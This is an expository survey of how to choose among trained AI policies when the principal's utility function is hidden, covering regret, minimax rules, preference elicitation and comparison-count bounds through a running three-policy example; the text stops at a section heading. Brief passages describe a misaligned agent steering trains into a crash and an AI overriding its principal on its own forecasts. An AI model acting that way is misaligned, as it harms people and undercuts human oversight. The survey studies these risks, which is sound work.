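# Choosing among trained AI policies without knowing the principal's utility function

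## Choosing a policy for someone whose preferences are hidden

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions. For example, a chatbot maps prompts to responses, and an organ allocation algorithm matches donor hearts to patients. Developers can train many policies for the same job by changing the training data or goals, and someone then has to choose one. The *principal* is the person or body whose preferences determine which policy is best. Principals often leave the choice to someone else, such as a developer, a public agency or another AI system.

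Whoever chooses a policy has a *candidate set*, the policies on offer, and can run each one, sample its responses and measure its results. They do not know the principal's *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the principal prefers outcomes with higher numbers and, when results are uncertain, policies with higher expected numbers. The principal usually cannot state this function either.

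Success means low *regret*, which is the utility of the best candidate minus the utility of the chosen one. A choice is *near-best* if its regret is below a tolerance fixed in advance. Regret only compares the candidates with each other, so a choice can have zero regret and still be a bad policy if all the candidates are bad.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a company has trained three versions of an assistant and tested each for helpfulness and caution, on scales from 0 to 1. A policy's *outcome vector* lists its average score on each measured objective. Suppose also that the principal has a *linear utility*, which is a weighted sum of these averages, with an unknown weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on caution.

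| Policy | Helpfulness | Caution | Utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w | w is above 4/7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | w is between 3/7 and 4/7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7w | w is below 3/7 |

No policy beats another on both objectives, so the choice depends on the weight w, and more testing will not settle it. A beats B when 0.7w > 0.4, or w > 4/7 (about 0.57). C beats B when 0.7w < 0.3, or w < 3/7 (about 0.43). At w = 1/2, A and C both score 0.55 and lose to B.

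The chooser therefore only needs to know which of three intervals contains w. Some mistakes lose more utility than others. If w is 0.8, policies A, B and C have utilities of 0.76, 0.60 and 0.34, so choosing B loses 0.16 and choosing C loses 0.42. A chooser who knows nothing about w can pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret (the minimax regret rule) or ask the principal.

The usual question is a *comparison query*, which asks the principal which of two options they prefer. If the principal prefers A to B, w is above 4/7 and the search is over. If the principal prefers A to C, the chooser learns only that w is above 1/2, and B may still be best.

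Asking a principal which of two outcome vectors they prefer cannot reveal the absolute size of their utility weights. A principal with linear utility prefers one vector to another when the weighted sum of the differences between them is positive, and multiplying every weight by ten does not change the sign. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the scale in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, for instance by making the weights sum to 1. Some convention is needed because a bound such as "regret below 0.05" is meaningless without units. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) deliberately leave the scale free in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*. In their model, a user answers "indistinguishable" when two policies differ by less than a small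 fixed amount of utility. Scaling up all the weights equally does not change which policy is best, but it increases the differences in utility and so describes a more discerning user.

### Why the principal does not just state the weights

Shao and colleagues use comparisons because users find it hard to give numbers such as "3 for scenery, 2 for traffic and 1 for road surface", especially when one decision leads to another. They acknowledge that a route planner could compute the best policy directly if it had those numbers.

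A principal who can specify numerical weights may still dislike the resulting policy. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and so asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The policy trained on those weights may not behave as the user expected, because it is hard to predict how a change in weights will alter a language model's behaviour. Developers have the same trouble, and often train models under several weightings to see how they behave.

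Relying on a rough version of the utility function can lead to catastrophe even when its errors are small. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simple model with a finite number of world states. The agent's values may differ from human ones on some fraction of those states, and it can bring about whichever state it values most. If humans regard no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophe. The paper gives the example of a railway junction with four possible settings, which humans value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees exactly on the first three but values the crash at 1 would steer both trains into it.

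The theorem shows that such a faulty copy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. It also concerns an agent that can reach any state. Someone choosing among A, B and C with a faulty utility function can do no worse than the worst of the three. This is an advantage of choosing from a small tested set, though it depends on the quality of the tests.

### One response, one policy or one provider

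Researchers have studied three versions of the problem, which differ in what the chooser selects and in the assumptions made about the principal's preferences.

**One response per prompt.** Here the policy stays fixed and the chooser picks among its outputs. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) start with a *reference policy*, an existing model that can generate any number of responses. In this setting, a *reward function* scores each response to each prompt as 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The principal's true reward function is hidden, but it belongs to a known *reward class*, the set of reward functions the chooser treats as possible.

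They also assume *coverage*, which means that for practically every prompt, the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least γ. Then the chance that k independent responses are all bad is at most (1 − γ)^k, which is at most e^(−γk). Drawing k ≥ (1/γ) log(1/ε) responses therefore gives a probability of at least 1 − ε that one or more is good. If one response in ten is good and the chooser accepts a 1% risk of drawing no good ones, 47 draws are enough.

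The chooser then has 47 responses but doesn't know which are good. Hanneke and colleagues learn a selector from earlier prompts on which someone has marked the acceptable responses. Some reward classes are so rich that no amount of this data is enough, and whether a class is too rich depends on its "alignment dimension".

The principal must choose one whole policy and accept its strengths and weaknesses together, whereas someone picking individual responses could use A's answer to one prompt and C's to the next. The candidates may be a handful of finished models or every policy that training could produce. The usual assumption is that utility is linear, so the reward class contains every possible weighting, which in the example above means every w from 0 to 1.

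Heart allocation is a realistic example. Zilberstein and colleagues score allocation policies on six objectives, including life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. In their simulations, a greedy policy, which gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, averages 10.21 life years per donor and gives transplants to 60.8% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients. A policy optimised for stakeholders' preferences averages 10.10 life years and gives transplants to 66.2% of these patients. The choice between them depends on whether a tenth of a life year per heart is worth more than five percentage points of access for disadvantaged patients, which the simulations can't determine.

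The choice of what to compare in a query matters a good deal. Earlier surveys on organ allocation asked people whether patient X or patient Y should get the organ. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends, because stakeholders know what they want the system to achieve, while optimisation should work out which individual decisions achieve it. Shao and colleagues have a related worry about comparing single runs. If one policy gives good and bad results at random and another always gives mediocre ones, comparing one run of each will make one policy look better without showing the chooser how the principal feels about the two policies.

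One remedy is to describe a policy by a short list of representative runs and their probabilities. For example, a road route to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours the tenth time, while the subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so a utility linear in average travel time favours it, but many people with a plane to catch would take the subway. A linear utility can represent their preference only if the chance of a long delay is itself one of the measured objectives, so much of the work is deciding what to measure. A chooser who cannot question every principal may instead prepare a short menu of policies that includes a near-best option for each possible weighting of the objectives.

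**One provider.** Unlike the candidates in the two versions above, companies react to how the principal chooses. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies, among other arrangements, a market in which each provider commits to a model, and the user evaluates all the models and then deals only with the one that serves them best. The user can judge how well each model works for them, but each provider has built its model to serve that provider's own ends.

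The assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions, perhaps shifted by a constant, is close to the user's. Imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model is designed to promote both good treatment and its sponsor's drugs. No single model's objective matches the doctor's, but if all the relevant companies take part, the commercial biases cancel in the average, leaving the doctor's utility.

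### Do people have a utility function at all?

All three versions assume that a hidden utility function exists. The mathematical justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

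*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some values have no common measure, so people have *preferential gaps*, where they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Its example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to material security without political freedom. Experiments have found such gaps, and the paper concludes that utility functions are "at best, approximate" representations of people's preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the same idea about values to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values cannot all be ranked on a single scale.

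Gaps in a person's preferences also distort the data a system learns from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the system, because they may pick at random and choose differently the next time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already supply much of the reply. They accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that people are typically willing to trade off their values within a given context, so a local utility function fits. Choosing an assistant for one company's help desk is such a context, since it requires ranking a few candidates for one purpose rather than all possible lives or societies. Some evidence suggests that even a linear utility function is a decent approximation at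 this scale, though clearly not an exact fit. Zilberstein and colleagues fitted one to each of 26 participants and correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further comparisons.

Where gaps remain, the chooser can keep several utility functions and count one option as better only when all of them agree. Suppose the principal in the example can only narrow w down to between 0.3 and 0.7. None of the three policies is then best throughout that range, but B is never more than 0.09 below the best. A policy can therefore be near-best even when there is no single true utility function, but the chooser cannot claim to have found the principal's favourite, because the principal has none.

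Linear utility has another weakness that a better estimate of w would not fix. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that weighted sums let a high score on one value make up for a severe failure on another, and that they can never select certain reasonable compromises. In the example, B would become such a compromise if its scores dropped to 0.5 on both objectives. Neither A nor C would beat it on both, but for every w at least one of them has a utility of 0.55 or more, so B would never be chosen. A principal who insists on at least 0.4 for both helpfulness and caution would still pick B, because no other candidate qualifies. This objection seems decisive against using weights alone where some failures are unacceptable. It is less of a problem if the chooser applies hard limits first and uses weights only to compare the remaining candidates. Benavoli and colleagues do something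 similar for shutdown instructions, giving them strict priority over the rest of the task.

### Whose forecast counts?

Even if the chooser knows the principal's utility function exactly, the two may still disagree about which policy is best, because expected utility depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose w is 0.7 and the chooser is an AI system. It forecasts that policy A will score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on caution, which gives A a utility of 0.69, against 0.60 for B. The principal thinks the tests were too easy and expects A's helpfulness in real use to be 0.6. By that forecast, A's utility is 0.48, so B is better. An AI that maximises the principal's utility according to its own beliefs will pick A, even though the principal wants B.

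One proposal is that the AI should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the principal's beliefs as well as their values. The obvious worry is that this ignores what the AI knows. If the AI somehow knew the winning lottery numbers, surely it should buy the ticket, even though its principal thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money.

A principal also has beliefs about the AI. They will approve of a policy of buying lottery tickets when the AI is confident if they consider it reliable about lotteries, but not if they have seen it make wild claims about them. On this view, the AI's forecasts should get as much weight as the principal has reason to give them. A principal who wrongly distrusts a good forecast will therefore get a worse policy. That seems acceptable when the principal and the AI disagree sharply and there is no time to run a test, since the alternative is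 a system that overrides people whenever it is confident. When there is time, testing the candidate policies under realistic conditions removes much of the disagreement.

The same issue affects what can be learned from comparison queries. Someone who ignores a possible disaster may think it very unlikely or may not much care about it, and their choices look the same either way. Benavoli and colleagues accept this and learn a single function that predicts choices between courses of action, without separating probabilities from tastes, so it also reflects the principal's beliefs, including mistaken ones. Zilberstein and colleagues instead ask about hypothetical results stated as facts, so that the answers reflect only values. Their method still depends on beliefs about outcomes, which come from a simulator that predicts each policy's results from historical transplant records. A principal who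 agrees with all the weights can therefore still reject the chosen policy because they distrust the simulator.

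## Proofs about choosing by the worst case

A chooser who cannot question the principal can still discard some policies and limit how much utility a wrong choice would lose. Doing so requires the outcome vector of every candidate policy and an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every utility function the principal might have. For policies A, B and C, U initially contains the utility functions for all weights w from 0 to 1. The guarantees below hold for every utility function in U but may not hold for others.

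### Dominance, maximin and minimax regret

The chooser can start by dropping dominated policies. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. For policies that act over many steps, Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, requires the scores to be at least as high in every state. A principal who wants more of each objective loses nothing when dominated policies are dropped, even if their utility is not linear. But the test often removes few policies. None of A, B and C dominates another, and Weng notes that the number of undominated policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

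*Maximin* ranks the remaining policies by their lowest utility over U and picks the highest:

max over x of [ min over u in U of u(x) ]

*Minimax regret* ranks them by how far they might fall short of the best candidate. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, build up the definition in stages. The pairwise regret of x against y is the most that y could beat x by, for any u in U. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any candidate. The rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

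min over x of [ max over y and over u in U of ( u(y) − u(x) ) ]

The main alternative is to assign each utility function a probability (a *prior* on U) and pick the policy with the highest average utility. With linear utility, only the average weight matters, so a uniform prior on w gives the same choice as assuming w = 1/2.

All of these rules choose B when the chooser knows nothing about w. A principal who cares only about caution gets 0.2 from A but would get 0.9 from C, so A's maximum regret is 0.7, and C's is the same by symmetry. B always gives 0.6, and its maximum regret is 0.3. If the principal then says they prefer A to C, w must be at least 0.5.

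| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w from 0 to 1** | | | |
| Lowest utility | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Maximum regret | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average utility, uniform prior | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **w from 0.5 to 1** | | | |
| Lowest utility | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Maximum regret | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average utility, uniform prior | 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

Minimax regret switches to A, while maximin stays with B. Maximin compares only the values at w = 0.5, where A is worth 0.55 and B 0.60. Choosing B avoids a possible loss of 0.05 but risks a loss of 0.30 if the principal cares only about helpfulness. Minimax regret takes both losses into account because it compares A and B under each utility function.

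The maximin choice also depends on how the chooser scales the weights, which so far sum to 1. Suppose the chooser fixes the weight on helpfulness at 1 and lets the weight on caution be any t from 0 to 1. The possible principals are the same, but A is now worth 0.9 + 0.2t and B is worth 0.6 + 0.6t. A therefore has the higher guaranteed utility (0.9 against 0.6), and maximin picks A. Minimax regret picks A on both scales, though rescaling can change its choice in other examples. The scale matters because both rules compare amounts of utility across possible principals.

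Averaging over a uniform prior also favours A after the answer. A has the higher average only if the mean of w is above 4/7, so a chooser who thought w was probably just above 0.5 would keep B. But A's expected regret is at most 0.05 under any prior on the remaining weights, because expected regret cannot exceed the maximum regret.

### Choosing the next question

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) use these rules to decide which questions to ask as well as what to recommend. Their motivating example is the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which allocates scarce housing.

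The method starts with a *polyhedral* uncertainty set, a bounded, flat-sided region of possible weights. The set can include any prior knowledge expressed as linear inequalities, such as "no weight is negative" or "access matters at least as much as cost". With two objectives whose weights sum to 1, the region is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle.

Each answer then rules out part of the region. If the principal prefers x to y, their weights u satisfy u·(x − y) ≥ 0, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. People sometimes answer inconsistently, so the method only requires u·(x − y) ≥ −ε, where ε is an error allowance for that question. The allowances across all questions can total at most a budget Γ. In the example, A's utility minus C's is 1.4w − 0.7. If the principal answers "A", then w ≥ 0.5 with no allowance and w ≥ 0.45 with an allowance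 of 0.07. The allowance raises A's maximum regret from 0.05 to 0.085.

The budget covers mistakes between options that the principal values almost equally. An earlier method capped the number of wrong answers, regardless of how large the errors were, which Vayanos and colleagues consider needlessly conservative. But under their approach, if the principal misreads a question and picks a much worse option, the resulting cut can remove the principal's true utility function from the region, which voids the guarantee. The chooser must also set Γ in advance, for instance from an estimate of how noisy people's answers are.

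To pick the next question under maximin, the method solves

max over questions, min over answers, max over policies, min over u in the remaining set, of u·x

For each possible question, the method calculates the best guaranteed utility after each answer and assumes it will get the least helpful answer. It asks the question with the highest resulting guarantee, cuts the region according to the actual answer, and repeats. The regret version uses maximum regret instead of guaranteed utility, with the maxima and minima adjusted to match. Planning a whole sequence of questions is much harder, so the method treats each question as if it were the last. After the final question, it recommends the maximin or minimax-regret policy for the remaining region.

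The example has three possible first questions. Asking about A and B ends the search if the principal prefers A. If they prefer B, the smallest maximum regret is 0.1, from choosing C rather than B, because B could still be 0.3 short of the best policy. Asking about B and C gives the same results with A and C swapped. Asking about A and C leaves a maximum regret of 0.05 whichever way the principal answers, so the regret version selects that question. The maximin version ranks all three questions equally, because each guarantees a utility of 0.6 after the least helpful answer, and B already guarantees 0.6 without any questions.

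Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that no number of questions can raise the guaranteed utility if the set of possible recommendations is convex. The set is convex, for example, when the chooser may pick a policy by lottery and cares about expected results. Suppose only A and C are on offer. Either one alone guarantees 0.2, and asking which the principal prefers raises the guarantee to 0.55. But a coin toss between them guarantees an expected 0.55 without asking. No question can improve on this, because a principal with w = 1/2 gets 0.55 from A, from C and from every lottery between them.

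The proof does not apply to regret. In the same example, the coin toss has a maximum regret of 0.35, and a single truthful answer reduces it to zero. A chooser who looks only at guaranteed utility could therefore conclude that asking is pointless, even though one question would identify the best policy.

For a finite list of candidates, even working out how good a set of questions is can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Vayanos and colleagues rewrite the problem as a mixed-binary linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The program's size grows exponentially with the number of questions chosen in advance, but choosing one question at a time keeps it manageable.

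### Regret for policies that act over many steps

The statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret in the 1950s without endorsing it. He and most later writers applied it to uncertainty about the state of the world. Boutilier and colleagues applied it to a decision system's uncertainty about its user's utility function, in problems such as configuring a product with many features. They also used it to decide which questions to ask the user and when to stop asking.

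*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended the idea to sequential policies. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent takes an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is again a weighted sum, this time of these frequencies, with the unknown rewards as the weights.

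The reward class is broader than in the example with three policies. Every action in every state can have its own unknown reward, as long as linear inequalities bound the possible rewards. The main restriction is that each reward depends on a single step and the rewards add up over time. The model fits a principal who cares about the order of events only if each state's description records that order.

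If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, then no policy has an expected value more than δ higher under any reward function in the set. Maximin methods for uncertain transition probabilities can work through the task one step at a time, imagining an opponent who picks the worst case at each step. For regret, this would let the opponent change the principal's rewards from step to step and so exaggerate the possible loss. To compute δ, Regan and Boutilier instead keep a list of reward functions, each paired with its best policy. They find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the list, search for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, add that pair to the list, and repeat until no pair gives more regret than those already listed.

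Each question to the principal asks whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b, the midpoint of the range still possible. A principal who finds such numbers awkward can instead answer an equivalent question about a gamble. The obvious strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest range, but the paper recommends weighting each range by how often the current policy, or its strongest rival, takes that action in that state. If neither policy ever takes it, its reward can stay unknown. A chooser can therefore prove that a policy is near-best while much of the reward function is still unknown.

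A large number of possible rivals can make the search difficult. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) shows that the search needs to consider only nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. This test is stricter than Pareto's. The weakened version of B with 0.5 on both objectives passes Pareto's test but is not optimal for any w. In randomly generated problems with 64 states, the average number of nondominated policies rose from about 2 when the reward had two dimensions to about 6,100 when it had eight.

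Keeping only some of the policies makes the calculation faster but less exact. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) gives an algorithm that bounds the resulting error. After each answer, the system shrinks the set of possible rewards, drops policies that are no longer optimal for any of them, adds new ones and recomputes the minimax regret. It stops when this regret falls below a tolerance τ. If, for every possible reward function, the best policy on the shortened list is within e of the best policy overall, the computed regret is too low by at most e, so the true maximum regret is below τ + e.

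### Learning from demonstrations

A principal who cannot state their weights may still be able to do the task, or know someone who can. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. Their method uses an expert's demonstrations to search for a policy that matches the expert's average results on each measured feature, such as speed or following distance.

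They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. A policy's value is then w·μ, where μ lists its expected feature totals, with later steps discounted. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ε for every allowed w

The learner does not have to discover w, because two policies with the same feature totals are equally good under every linear reward.

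To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds needed is at most roughly proportional to k/ε² for a fixed discount rate. The chooser can then pick a policy from the collection at random, with suitable probabilities, or a person can examine at most k + 1 of the policies and pick one. At least one of those will be within ε of the expert under the true weights.

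The expert's averages are themselves estimates. By the theorem, (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where γ is the discount factor. For two features, a tolerance of 10% of the highest possible total and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 1,750, though fewer may be enough in practice. The result depends only mildly on linearity, provided the features capture nearly everything that matters. The extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features.

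Regret compares a policy with the best candidate for each w, whereas Abbeel and Ng, who use an expert's demonstrations, measure the worst case against the expert. Matching the expert gives a near-best policy only if the expert is near-best. Suppose an expert averages 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.4 on caution. Tossing a coin between A and B gives the same averages, so it is as good as the expert for every w. But if w is 0, the coin toss is worth 0.4 and C is worth 0.9.

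Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, keep the assumption of linear rewards but allow the learner to outperform the expert. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy, or a lottery over policies, and an opponent picks the weights. The learner tries to maximise its smallest possible advantage:

max over lotteries of [ min over w of ( w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert) ) ]

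This value cannot be negative if the learner can copy the expert, because copying gains zero. It is positive if some lottery beats the expert on every objective. Suppose the expert averages 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.4 on caution. Choosing B six times out of seven and A once gives averages of about 0.64 and 0.54, which is 0.14 better than the expert for every w from 0 to 1.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which repeatedly trains a policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the objectives on which that policy compares worst with the expert. A random draw from the resulting policies does nearly as well as the best lottery. Given enough examples, the method guarantees a policy nearly as good as the expert's, and sometimes finds a substantially better one. It also works without an expert. There is then no expert performance to subtract,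 so the game becomes maximin over lotteries, which for A, B and C again gives B.

Neither method protects a principal who cares about something the features leave out, such as hazards that an expert driver avoids but nobody thought to measure.

### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Critics often call methods of this kind over-conservative. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, their trial of the method by Vayanos and colleagues. The criticism seems right for maximin. Regan and Boutilier make it themselves, and the example supports them, because maximin still chooses B after an answer that leaves A at most 0.05 short.

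Minimax regret can also be too cautious. Suppose a chooser is 95% sure that w is 0.9 and 5% sure that it is 0. The rule does not use these probabilities and selects B, whose maximum regret is 0.3. But A's expected value is about 0.80, and B's is only 0.60. If the chooser has good reason to trust those probabilities and cannot ask anything, averaging is clearly better.

Boutilier and colleagues reply that such figures are often hard to defend, because it is difficult to construct a reasonable prior over the utility functions of a wide range of users. Setting bounds is usually much easier. They add that a good average is "cold comfort" to someone whose own result is far from the best. For example, some clients buying goods through automated systems wanted a guaranteed limit on how much more money they might have saved, even when a large loss was unlikely. A compromise is to guard against all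 but the least likely few per cent of reward functions, but this gives no guarantee for those cases.

Their stronger reply is that the chooser can usually ask. In the example with the 5% doubt, asking whether the principal prefers A to B settles the choice, and if they prefer A, minimax regret picks A too. A large maximum regret is then a reason to ask another question before choosing. This reply answers most of the objection when questions take little effort and the principal is available, but it does not help when one choice has to serve people whom nobody can consult.

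Boutilier and colleagues also acknowledge that minimax regret violates the principle of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the chooser knows that w is at least 0.25 and the only candidates are A and B. A's maximum regret is 0.225 and B's is 0.3, so the rule selects A. Adding C raises A's maximum regret to 0.35 and leaves B's at 0.3, so the rule now selects B, even though C isn't chosen and the chooser has learned nothing new about the principal. A developer who decides which policies are candidates could exploit this by including one that has no chance of winning. Fixing the candidate set before computing any regrets prevents this. Asking more questions also helps, because once a policy's maximum regret reaches zero, adding a policy that no remaining utility function ranks above it cannot change the result.

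## Proofs about how many comparisons are enough

Each comparison takes the principal's time and attention, so a chooser needs to know how many are enough. With n candidates and a principal who makes no mistakes, n − 1 comparisons are always enough to find the best policy. The chooser compares the first two, keeps the winner, compares it with the third, and so on. This works for any utility function because it relies only on a consistent ranking. Without further assumptions, no method can do better, since each comparison rules out at most one policy and n − 1 policies must be ruled out.

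Two questions are enough to choose among policies A, B and C. For 1,000 policies, 999 are enough, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each. These counts assume error-free answers and a finite list of policies, but training can often produce an unlimited range of them.

Far fewer comparisons can be enough if utility is linear. With two objectives, the chooser can drop every policy that is not best for any w and arrange the rest in order of helpfulness. As w rises, the best policy moves along this list in one direction. Comparing two neighbours in the middle therefore shows which half contains the best policy. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the best of 1,000 policies in at most ten comparisons.

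With more objectives, there is no such order. Shao and colleagues note that, by an earlier result, the number of comparisons may have to grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even when utility is linear. They avoid this by also asking about policies that are not among the candidates.

### What no method can avoid

A weaker assumption than linearity is that utility is *monotone*, meaning that it never falls when a score rises. Suppose an agency wants the outcome vector that maximises the sum of two people's utilities, and may pick any vector of non-negative scores whose squares sum to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the agency knows only that both utilities are monotone, any procedure that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 needs, in the worst case, a number of bits of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, d.

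The proof uses vectors that score equally on half the objectives and zero on the rest. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 such vectors. None beats another on every objective, so a monotone utility can give 1 to any collection of them and 0 to every other permitted vector. Each person then has, in effect, a private list of acceptable vectors. The highest possible sum of their utilities is 2 if the lists overlap and at most 1 if they do not, so finding the best vector also shows whether they overlap. By a standard theorem, checking for an overlap takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries, which grows exponentially with the number of objectives. One comparison yields at most about 1.6 bits, so the number of comparisons needed also grows exponentially.

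The theorem concerns two people's combined welfare, whereas a single principal could name a favourite among the 184,756 vectors in 18 bits. Comparisons convey the same information much more slowly. If a principal accepts only one vector, every comparison that leaves it out ends in a tie, so finding it can take more than 92,000 comparisons. Both arguments rely on all-or-nothing utilities and require finding the exact best vector. They show that monotonicity alone is too weak an assumption, but not that utility has to be linear.

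For linear utility, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a much lower limit. Estimating the utility of every permitted vector to within ε takes at least d log(1/ε) comparisons, up to a constant factor. This is because at least (1/ε)^(d−1) weightings, again up to a constant factor, differ from one another by more than this tolerance allows. Each comparison has three possible answers, so Q comparisons can distinguish at most 3^Q weightings. With six objectives and ε = 0.05, there are about 20⁵ = 3.2 million weightings to distinguish, ignoring the constant factor, and distinguishing them takes at least 14 comparisons.

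Choosing from a short list can take fewer comparisons, as A, B and C show. But a chooser who has learned the weights this accurately can pick from any later set of such vectors with regret of at most 2ε, which a small maximum regret over the current candidates does not guarantee.

### Binary search on the weights

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that comes close to this limit. With two objectives, the first question is in effect whether the principal prefers a score of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on caution, or the reverse. The answer shows whether w is above 1/2. If it is, the next choice is between 1/3 on helpfulness alone and 1 on caution alone, which are equally good when w = 3/4. Each answer halves the interval that contains w.

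With d objectives, the weights can vary in d − 1 independent directions, and the chooser repeats the search in each one. This confines the weights to a small cube, and the chooser takes its centre as the estimate. If every answer is free of error, on the order of d log(d/ε) questions are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true weights. For six objectives and ε = 0.05, the calculation gives about 25 questions.

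The chooser must be able to construct any option the search requires, including options no real policy could achieve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that people may find questions about such artificial options hard to interpret.

The proofs also show why existing records of comparisons may not be a substitute for new comparisons. Suppose that in every recorded pair, one option scores higher on all objectives. Every principal with positive weights would then give the same answers, so no amount of this data reveals the weights. The data can still be enough to predict answers to further questions of the same kind. Good predictions on held-out comparisons therefore do not show that the estimated weights are accurate enough to choose between policies that involve trade-offs.

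### Measuring policies against a benchmark

The method of Shao and colleagues compares policies that training can produce, and lotteries over them. It assumes a known Markov decision process, so the chooser can compute the best policy for any given weights. The principal's precision limit, η, is the largest difference in utility that they cannot detect. The method has four steps:

1. For each objective, the chooser computes the policy that scores highest on it. The principal compares these d policies, and the favourite becomes the benchmark. If η is small enough, the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2d) of the best policy's utility.
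2. Without asking anything, the chooser adds policies whose outcome vectors point in directions that the earlier ones do not cover. At each stage it takes the policy that reaches furthest in a new direction.
3. The chooser estimates the ratio of each added policy's utility to the benchmark's. It offers the principal either the added policy or a lottery that runs the benchmark with probability α and otherwise does nothing, which is worth zero. It adjusts α by binary search until the principal cannot tell the two apart. If the added policy is worth more than the benchmark, the lottery uses the added policy instead.
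4. The ratios give a set of linear equations. The chooser solves them for the weights, up to scale, and computes the best policy for those weights.

In the running example, suppose w is 0.8 and η is 0.01. A scores highest on helpfulness and C on caution. The principal prefers A to C, so A becomes the benchmark. A is worth 0.76 and C is worth 0.34, so the true ratio of C's value to A's is about 0.447. The principal would choose a 1/2 chance of A over C, but would choose C over a 1/4 or 3/8 chance of A. A 7/16 chance of A is worth 0.3325, which the principal cannot distinguish from C. Setting the ratio to 7/16 and solving for w gives an estimate of 0.807 after five questions.

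In general, the method takes order d log(d/η) questions. For the basic version, the proven upper bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A variant ignores directions in which no policy reaches far, and its regret is at most of order d^(13/6) η^(1/3).

The number of questions is similar to the bound of Ge and colleagues, but η plays a different role from ε. The chooser sets ε as a target and can reach it by asking more questions, whereas η measures how finely the principal can discriminate, which more questions do not change. The regret bound depends on the cube root of η, so η must be a thousand times smaller to make the bound ten times smaller. For six objectives, d^(13/6) is about 49, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless η is tiny. The method may do much better in practice, as it does in the example, where the estimate correctly picks A. Shao and colleagues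 leave open whether the cube root is necessary.

The "do nothing" option is also harder to define for an AI assistant than for a route planner, for which staying at home is a natural zero. An assistant that refuses every request scores zero on helpfulness but probably scores well on caution, so the chooser would have to describe an imaginary assistant that scores zero on both.

### Showing a whole policy to a person

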